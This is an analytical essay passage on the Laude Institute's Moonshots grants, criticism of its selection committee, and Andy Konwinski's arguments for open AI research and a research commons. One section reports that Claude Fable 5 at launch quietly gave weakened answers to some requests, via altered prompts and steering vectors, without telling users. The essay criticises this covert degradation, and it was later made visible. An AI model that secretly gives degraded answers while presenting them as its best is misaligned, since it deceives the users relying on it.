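Moonshots put the 2024 paper's idea of research centres into practice. Laude Institute's 2025 call for proposals, *Moonshots*, covered science, frontline healthcare, civic discourse and workforce reskilling. Each team needed a permanent computer science professor in the US or Canada as its leader, and two to four co-leaders. Laude planned to give $250,000 to two teams in each area. They would have six months to produce a benchmark with a prize, an open-source proof of concept, a paper setting out their aim, and a proposal for a lab costing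 at least $10 million over three to five years.

Laude counted 125 proposals from about 600 researchers at 47 institutions, although the timeline in Laude Institute's *Announcing Moonshots // ONE* (2026) gives 120 final applications. It announced the winners in April 2026:

| Area | University | Aim | Selection committee members on the team |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Science | UCLA | AI that makes and proves mathematical conjectures | none |
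| Science | Chicago | Weather forecasts for regions with little data | none |
| Healthcare | Stanford | A simulation of a developing mammalian embryo | James Zou |
| Healthcare | Berkeley and UC San Francisco | Open software joining wearable-sensor data to health records | none |
| Reskilling | Stanford | Measuring AI's effect on more than 20 types of job, and tools to assist workers | Erik Brynjolfsson, Diyi Yang |
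| Reskilling | Carnegie Mellon | An AI teacher of physical trades | none |
| Civic discourse | Harvard and MIT | Structured online debate among millions of citizens | Michiel Bakker |
| Civic discourse | Cornell | AI assistants, moderators and an independent auditor for online discussion | David Rand |

None of the eight is mainly research on computer systems. The health-records project comes closest, because it builds shared infrastructure on existing open-source software.

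Laude also gave $200,000 to each of four runners-up and $100,000 to each of 13 honourable mentions. With the winners' $2 million, the seed grants came to $4.1 million. Laude had planned to fund one to four labs by the end of 2026, but by the spring it had committed to paying for only one in full and was looking for other funders to add more. The winners' six months have since run out, and it is unclear whether Laude has chosen a lab. One $10 million lab, the seed grants and the Berkeley grant would together cost about $29 million, not counting Slingshots or Laude's own staff.

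### Comparison with the Berkeley labs

Patterson led Moonshots himself, and Konwinski described the programme as bringing "the Patterson model" to AI research. It keeps some features of the Berkeley labs and changes others:

| | Berkeley labs | Moonshots labs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lifetime | About five years | Three to five years |
| People | Professors from several fields and their students, in one room | Three to five leaders, sometimes at different universities |
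| Choice of problem | The professors agree on it | Laude sets the area and the team proposes a problem |
| Results | Working software, often open source | Open-source work, plus a benchmark and a prize |
| Money | Government grants and corporate sponsors | Konwinski, other donors and possibly government |
| Companies' part | They supply machines, data and problems as well as money | The call does not require one |

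The last row may matter most. Konwinski and his fellow students relied on Facebook's job records and Amazon's machines, and a Moonshots team has to find its own equivalent, such as a hospital or a weather service. The Chicago team already has one, having helped bring better monsoon forecasts to 38 million farmers. Berkeley's AI Systems Lab follows the old model much more closely than Moonshots does.

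On the Laude Institute's Moonshots page, Patterson argues for the model by saying that $100 million of public money in his labs led to over a trillion dollars of economic value, or more than $10,000 per public dollar. Databricks, valued at $190 billion, would account for less than a fifth of that. Much of the rest would have to come from older work such as RISC, a simpler way to design processors. But IBM and Hennessy's group at Stanford developed similar processors around the same time, so some of that value would probably exist without Berkeley. Companies also helped pay for the labs, and investors later spent far more turning the research into products.

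Even if the public grants account for only 1% of the trillion, they returned a hundred times their cost. That figure is a much weaker guide to what the next lab will return, because Patterson counted only his own labs, which are among the most successful in computing. Because the money was public, the figure also supports government grants at least as well as it supports philanthropy.

### Bak-Coleman's criticism

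In November 2026 Joe Bak-Coleman, a scientist who studies how industry can bias research, attacked Moonshots on several grounds, the most serious being that members of the selection committee won grants. In *Oh Laude-y!* (2026), he listed 13 academics on the committee who could plausibly have applied and found eight of them on funded teams.

Laude's own lists confirm the central point, showing five of the 27 committee members on four of the eight winning teams. The other awards he counted went to runners-up and honourable mentions, including a second award for Zou. His count of 13 academics leaves out three others on the committee, and including them makes the share eight of 16.

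Laude named the committee on 8 October 2025, seven weeks before final proposals were due, so the members knew they were judges when their teams applied. Across all proposals, 6.4% won a $250,000 grant. Teams with a committee member won four. At the overall rate, that would take about 62 proposals from such teams, and the committee had only 27 members, so their teams almost certainly did better than average. This doesn't prove favouritism, because Laude picked leading researchers as judges, and they tend to write strong proposals.

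A recusal rule, under which judges take no part in decisions on their own proposals, would solve only part of this problem. Each area had two grants, so a judge who stepped aside from one proposal could still have marked down its rivals. Laude used the short abstracts to assign reviewers, so it could have kept judges away from their own teams' work, but its published account of the selection doesn't mention a recusal rule.

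Bak-Coleman also objects that the topics suit the technology industry. He argues that companies don't need to corrupt researchers if they can fund honest ones whose questions are convenient. He points to reskilling, which in his view assumes that AI will replace workers. This criticism fits the Carnegie Mellon project, whose premise is that physical work will be among the last kinds of work AI replaces. It fits the Stanford project less well, since that team will measure what happens to jobs and build tools meant to help people keep them. One runner-up, at Johns Hopkins, works on democratic control of AI. Still, Laude set the areas before anyone applied, and all four are about finding good uses for AI. A team that wanted to study whether companies should hold back some uses would have had to fit that question into one of those areas.

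Bak-Coleman's third complaint is about public money. He reports that the US National Science Foundation is putting $17.25 million into Moonshots, and links to a project listing for the award. If the figure is right, the award is more than four times the total of the seed grants and clearly departs from the 2024 plan, in which all of Laude's donations were to come from people who had profited from computer science. It would also make the missing recusal rule a matter of public concern. Some of his other sums are less reliable. His total of about $44 million matches the seed grants plus four $10 million labs, but Laude has promised only one lab. He also says the programme "nearly outspends" a $95 million budget at the foundation, apparently the one for social science, but even $44 million is less than half of that.

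### The link to Laude Ventures

The nonprofit overlaps with the for-profit fund that shares its name. Konwinski, whom Bak-Coleman introduces as a venture capitalist, helps run both. His partners at the fund, Pete Sonsini and Andrew Krioukov, were founding advisors to the institute. Patterson and Dean, two of the institute's three board members at the launch, had invested in the fund, and both helped choose the Moonshots winners.

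The arrangement could give the fund an early look at promising teams. On its home page, Laude still describes Slingshots as help for researchers "turning new research into startups or open source infrastructure". If a grant recipient started a company and Laude Ventures bought a stake, people who had directed charitable money to the research could profit from it. Comparing the fund's investments with the companies that recipients have founded would show whether this has happened. The open-source condition in the later Slingshots batches limits the fund's advantage, because rival investors and companies can use the same code. But Konwinski's first fund had relied on knowing the researchers before anyone else did, and access to the code doesn't give rivals that.

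## Konwinski's public case for open AI research, 2025 to 2026

Konwinski launched the institute in June 2025 on the grounds that good ideas are wasted if nobody ships them. A year later he was arguing that open research protects democracy. This much bigger claim needs more evidence, since grants to researchers can be worthwhile even if democracy is in no danger.

### The warning about China

In November 2025, on stage at the Cerebral Valley AI Summit, Konwinski said that the United States was losing its lead in AI research to China. "We're eating our corn seeds," he said, predicting that within five years "the big labs are gonna lose too." He was comparing published research, which the labs grew out of and now add to less and less, to the seed a farmer needs for the next year's crop. TechCrunch quoted him in *Databricks co-founder argues US must go open source to beat China* (2025).

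Konwinski's main evidence was that PhD students at Berkeley and Stanford would say they had read twice as many interesting AI ideas from Chinese companies as from American ones in the past year. This is an impression, and he didn't say how many students he had spoken to. The claim that American labs now share less about their research has better support. According to a 2026 Stanford report cited by The Information, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose their training software, the computing power they used or the size of their datasets. Semafor's *Laude Institute ramps efforts to bring more AI research to light* (2025) also described a drop in publishing by technology companies but gave no figures.

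It is harder to measure whether China is ahead in ideas. Chinese companies lead in open-weight models. According to Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026), eight of the ten most-used models in August on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, had open weights, and seven of those eight were Chinese. However, this ranking measures only how much the models are used on one service.

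Konwinski also pointed to the Transformer, the neural-network design behind today's language models, which Google researchers published in 2017. He said that the first nation to make another breakthrough of that size "will have the advantage." The example is awkward for him because Google published the design and its rival OpenAI built ChatGPT on it. A paper that everyone can read gives its home country no exclusive advantage, and Google's experience may be one reason labs now publish less. The best defence of Konwinski's claim is that researchers learn a lot from each other outside of papers, so the people around a discovery can take the next step sooner than readers abroad. He did complain in the same talk that the American habit of "scientists talking to scientists" had dried up.

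### From national advantage to control of AI

By June 2026 Konwinski was putting less emphasis on China. In *The fight to keep AI research in the open* (Heath, 2026), he described the industry's direction as "feudalism with better branding", in which two or three companies own the basic resource and everyone else rents it on their terms. Heath reported that the labs paid more than ten times what universities did, up from two or three times a decade ago, but gave no source for the figures.

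Konwinski said on Heath's podcast that "there's a difference between safety and centralized control." The distinction is useful because a lab can protect a dangerous model without being the only judge of who may use it, and a few companies could come to control AI without making it any safer.

Konwinski thought an open ecosystem could own the benchmarks that determine what models are built to do well, instead of trying to outspend the labs. Laude already has some of this influence, because Anthropic and other labs report their scores on Terminal-Bench. But the labs also use such scores to improve and sell their products, so a good open benchmark also helps the companies Konwinski wants to counterbalance.

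Konwinski, who is a venture capitalist himself, also called the incentives of AI's chief executives and venture capitalists "completely wrong."

### What Anthropic hid in Claude Fable 5

Konwinski's main example came from the same month. On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, then its most capable model for the general public, with several new restrictions. Heath wrote that Anthropic had quietly passed questions on cybersecurity, biology, AI research and distillation (training a rival model on Claude's answers) to an older model, Opus, without disclosing it. Anthropic's own documents show that it hid much less than that:

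| Subject of the request | What happened at launch | Did the user know? | After the change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cybersecurity | Opus 4.8 answered instead | Yes | Same |
| Biology and chemistry | Opus 4.8 answered instead | Yes | Same |
| Distillation | Opus 4.8 answered instead | Yes | Same |
| Building frontier language models | Fable answered, but Anthropic made it less effective | No | Opus 4.8 answers, and the user sees a notice |

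Anthropic announced the switches to Opus in its launch post and said it would tell users whenever one happened. It described the weakened answers only in the system card, the 319-page technical report on the model. Anthropic has since rewritten that passage, but the programmer Simon Willison (2026) quoted the original on his blog. The restriction covered requests about chip design, the early stages of training a large model, and spreading that training over many machines. Anthropic's methods included altering the user's prompt and adding "steering vectors", which push a model's internal calculations towards a chosen behaviour. Anthropic expected the restriction to affect about 0.03% of traffic.

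The policy was public, but users couldn't tell when it applied. A researcher who got a poor suggestion for training code couldn't know whether Fable had made a mistake or Anthropic had interfered. Fortune (2026) reported the critics' view that a tool should either do what the user asks or indicate that it won't.

In the revised *System Card* (2026), Anthropic said it imposed the restriction because it was worried about speeding up developers whose systems pose similar risks "without necessarily having commensurate safeguards", though it was unsure how severe the danger was. It kept the restriction hidden because users can probe a safeguard they can see, so a visible one takes longer to make robust, and Anthropic wanted to release Fable quickly. After an outcry from researchers, it apologised, saying "We made the wrong tradeoff" (quoted in Willison, 2026). By 11 June it had announced that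 it would make the restriction visible.

Konwinski later wrote that Anthropic "reversed course", but Anthropic ended only the secrecy, and a weaker model still answers these requests. The visible restrictions also affect a much larger amount of ordinary work than the hidden one did. When Anthropic ran Fable on Terminal-Bench 2.1, safeguards moved 20.9% of the runs to Opus. Fable scored 84.3%, while Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, scored 88%.

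In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on open models, accepted that Anthropic could openly block requests about cybersecurity and biology, but objected to misleading the user. Konwinski went further: "The problem is that they assumed the decision was theirs to make."

Lambert's position is easier to defend, because companies can normally decide what to sell as long as they are honest about it. Konwinski's best answer is his comparison of AI with railways and telecommunications. Lawmakers eventually required many of those companies to serve all customers on fair terms, and if AI is the same kind of resource, its owners can't expect to be free to refuse customers. But this argument supports regulating access to the labs' models, which Konwinski doesn't propose.

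According to Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, Anthropic suspended both models on 12 June after a US export-control directive and later restored them. Konwinski discussed the export controls on the podcast but left them out of his essay. The controls matter to his argument because he wants public money for the alternative, and governments can concentrate power too.

### Open Frontier and the July essay

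On 30 June the Laude Institute held Open Frontier, a one-day "working meeting" at the Exploratorium, a science museum in San Francisco. Heath (2026), in *The AI frontier is closing*, described researchers, academics and chief executives there as deeply worried that talent, data and computing power were concentrating in a few closed labs. Konwinski told them that the frontier "will not close on its own" but through the decisions of people like them.

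Heath's summary of the day included the view that artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most of what people can, is overhyped. That view is in tension with the alarm about power, because control of AI matters less if AI turns out to be less capable. Many of the guests already worked on open AI, so their agreement is weak evidence of what the wider field thinks.

The next day Konwinski, in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, set out the full argument:

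1. AI is becoming a basic productive resource, like railways, oil or electricity. Whoever controls such a resource influences who can build things, make money and gain power.
2. A few private companies increasingly hold the best models, the largest clusters and many of the best researchers. Others need their permission to work at the frontier.
3. The internet could have gone the same way. It didn't, because particular people chose to keep its protocols open, and whole industries then grew on top of them.
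4. Safety comes from finding and correcting errors, so more of the best researchers should be free to look for them.
5. Researchers therefore need a research commons, with shared computing power, models and staff, paid for by governments, donors and companies.

Konwinski concedes that advanced AI could enable cyberattacks and biological weapons, and he calls many leaders of the frontier labs thoughtful people facing hard problems. He doesn't want openness "at all costs", and he admits that a commons would never match the largest labs' budgets.

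### Whether the internet is a good precedent

A protocol is a set of written rules for exchanging data. Anyone can follow it for free, and each new user makes it more useful to the others. A new frontier model costs billions of dollars by Konwinski's own account, and its developer may replace it within months. Boaz Barak, who works on AI safety at OpenAI, also worries about concentrated power, but he points out in Windows on Theory's *All Watched Over* that computers became a tool for individuals in the 1970s because they got smaller and cheaper, whereas the most capable AI systems are getting bigger and more expensive.

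The internet was also easier than AI to share in pieces. The technology publisher Tim O'Reilly argued in a talk on 2 December 2026 that open source works because anyone can add or replace a part of a modular system. Tamari (2026) reports in *Tim O'Reilly keynote* that O'Reilly thinks we don't yet know what the "unit of sharing" is for AI. Konwinski could fix one rule in Hadoop and send the change back to the project, but there is no equally simple way to combine a thousand people's small repairs to a trained model.

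The best reply to the objection about cost is that the internet was expensive too. The US government paid for much of the early research and networks, which is partly why the protocols cost so little for everyone who came later. Models are similar in that training is expensive but copying the result costs almost nothing. Running them has also become cheaper. Mozilla found that the lowest price for a model at the level of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, fell about 60-fold in 45 months. But someone still has to pay to train the next model, so the precedent supports public funding more than the hope that openness will pay for itself.

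### Correcting errors after a release

"Safety is error correction," Konwinski writes, giving medicine and aviation as examples. But nobody can recall downloaded model weights the way regulators can withdraw a drug or ground an aircraft. In their June 2026 essay *Unsafe AI or Consolidated Power*, which Konwinski commented on in draft, Asawa and Gonzalez acknowledge that no one has a way to enforce safeguards on weights after a broad release.

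The computer scientist Yoav Artzi, whose research depends on open models, also takes this objection seriously. Safeguards on closed models can fail, but in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, Artzi compares them to locking a pistol in a cabinet instead of leaving it on the table. He adds that if a closed model hacks into someone's system, there is a company to hold liable.

Konwinski could answer that outsiders can correct errors without having the weights, as they did in the Fable episode. Researchers read the system card and objected, and Anthropic changed the policy within about two days. They could object only because Anthropic had disclosed the policy. Asawa and Gonzalez suggest a more dependable arrangement, in which trusted researchers examine a model's inner workings under secure conditions and the labs don't decide who gets access or what they may study. That would provide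 much of the error correction Konwinski wants with less risk of misuse.

Keeping weights closed may also reduce safety. In April 2026, when the hacking skills of Claude Mythos led some people to call for limits on open models, Lambert replied that such a broad policy could weaken cybersecurity.

### The four-month gap

How closed the frontier is depends partly on how far open models trail it. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, put the average gap at about four months in 2026, and Mozilla calculated 4.4 months. By Mozilla's figures, if the best closed model can do tasks that take a person 12 hours, the best open model can do tasks that take a person about seven.

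This counts against Konwinski's claim that work at the frontier increasingly requires a few companies' permission. Anyone with enough hardware can download a model that is nearly as good. But open weights alone don't make research open. Mozilla examined 16 notable open releases, and none came with the training data information that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. Outsiders can run and modify these models but can't retrace how the developers made them. American universities that use the leading open models also rely mostly on Chinese companies to keep releasing them.

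The gap is just as ambiguous for safety. If an open model will match a closed one in four months anyway, withholding the weights delays access only briefly, and one more open model adds little risk. But four months could still be very valuable if defenders use them to fix the software flaws that a new model can find.

The gap might also be longer if open models could not be distilled from closed ones. Anthropic says that developers in authoritarian countries have tried to distil Claude on a large scale. Lambert thinks Anthropic has published too little for its claims to be fully believable. If distillation does explain much of the open models' rapid progress, a commons that trained its models without it could fall further behind.

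### The research commons so far

Konwinski lists what the commons would need, including frontier-scale computing power, state-of-the-art models, top researchers and operational support. He doesn't say what any of it would cost or who would run it. Laude's whole $100 million would cover a tenth of the cost of even a $1 billion model.

His answer is that a smaller budget can push researchers towards new designs, safety techniques and tests that the big labs overlook. Lambert makes this case better because his version doesn't require open models to catch up with closed ones. He doesn't believe they ever will, Turing Post reports, but he expects them to be "the engine for the next ten years of AI research." This argument is convincing if the aim is new ideas, but less so for problems that appear only in the largest models. It also doesn't fit well with Konwinski's call for a "heavyweight contender".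 If open researchers can't train frontier models themselves, they will have to use the labs' models under conditions the labs set.

Konwinski also doesn't say what the commons should withhold, which is the biggest gap in the essay. Suppose researchers in the commons trained a model that could help someone design a dangerous virus. If they released the weights, they could never take them back. If they let only approved scientists use the model, they would be deciding who gets access, which is what Konwinski criticised Anthropic for.

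Asawa and Gonzalez have the best answer available: the people who decide shouldn't have a product to protect. They want nonprofit institutions, with lasting support from governments, industry and donors, that would share knowledge but not always release model weights. They compare this to medicine, where a company develops a drug but regulators and outside researchers help judge it. They admit that one blog post can't settle the design, and Konwinski hasn't publicly adopted their proposal.

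The resolution at Open Frontier does not appear to have led to a launch by December 2026. The description of Laude published with *Everything Is a Rollout* (Shaw and Marten, 2026), a talk at a conference for AI engineers, covers Slingshots and Moonshots but does not mention a commons. The $17.25 million of public money that Bak-Coleman reported is for Moonshots.

Mozilla reported two encouraging developments over the summer. The US government considered banning open-weight models and decided against it, and a major American lab resumed releasing weights. Funding for open models looks less secure. When Jensen Huang resigned as head of the chipmaker Nvidia in November, Lambert (2026), in *Open-source AI without Jensen*, expected the company's generous funding for them to end. Huang was back nine days after Lambert wrote this, but American open models evidently depend a lot on one company and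 the person who runs it. Lambert also warned that computing power was very scarce and that a commons would have to compete with the frontier labs for it.
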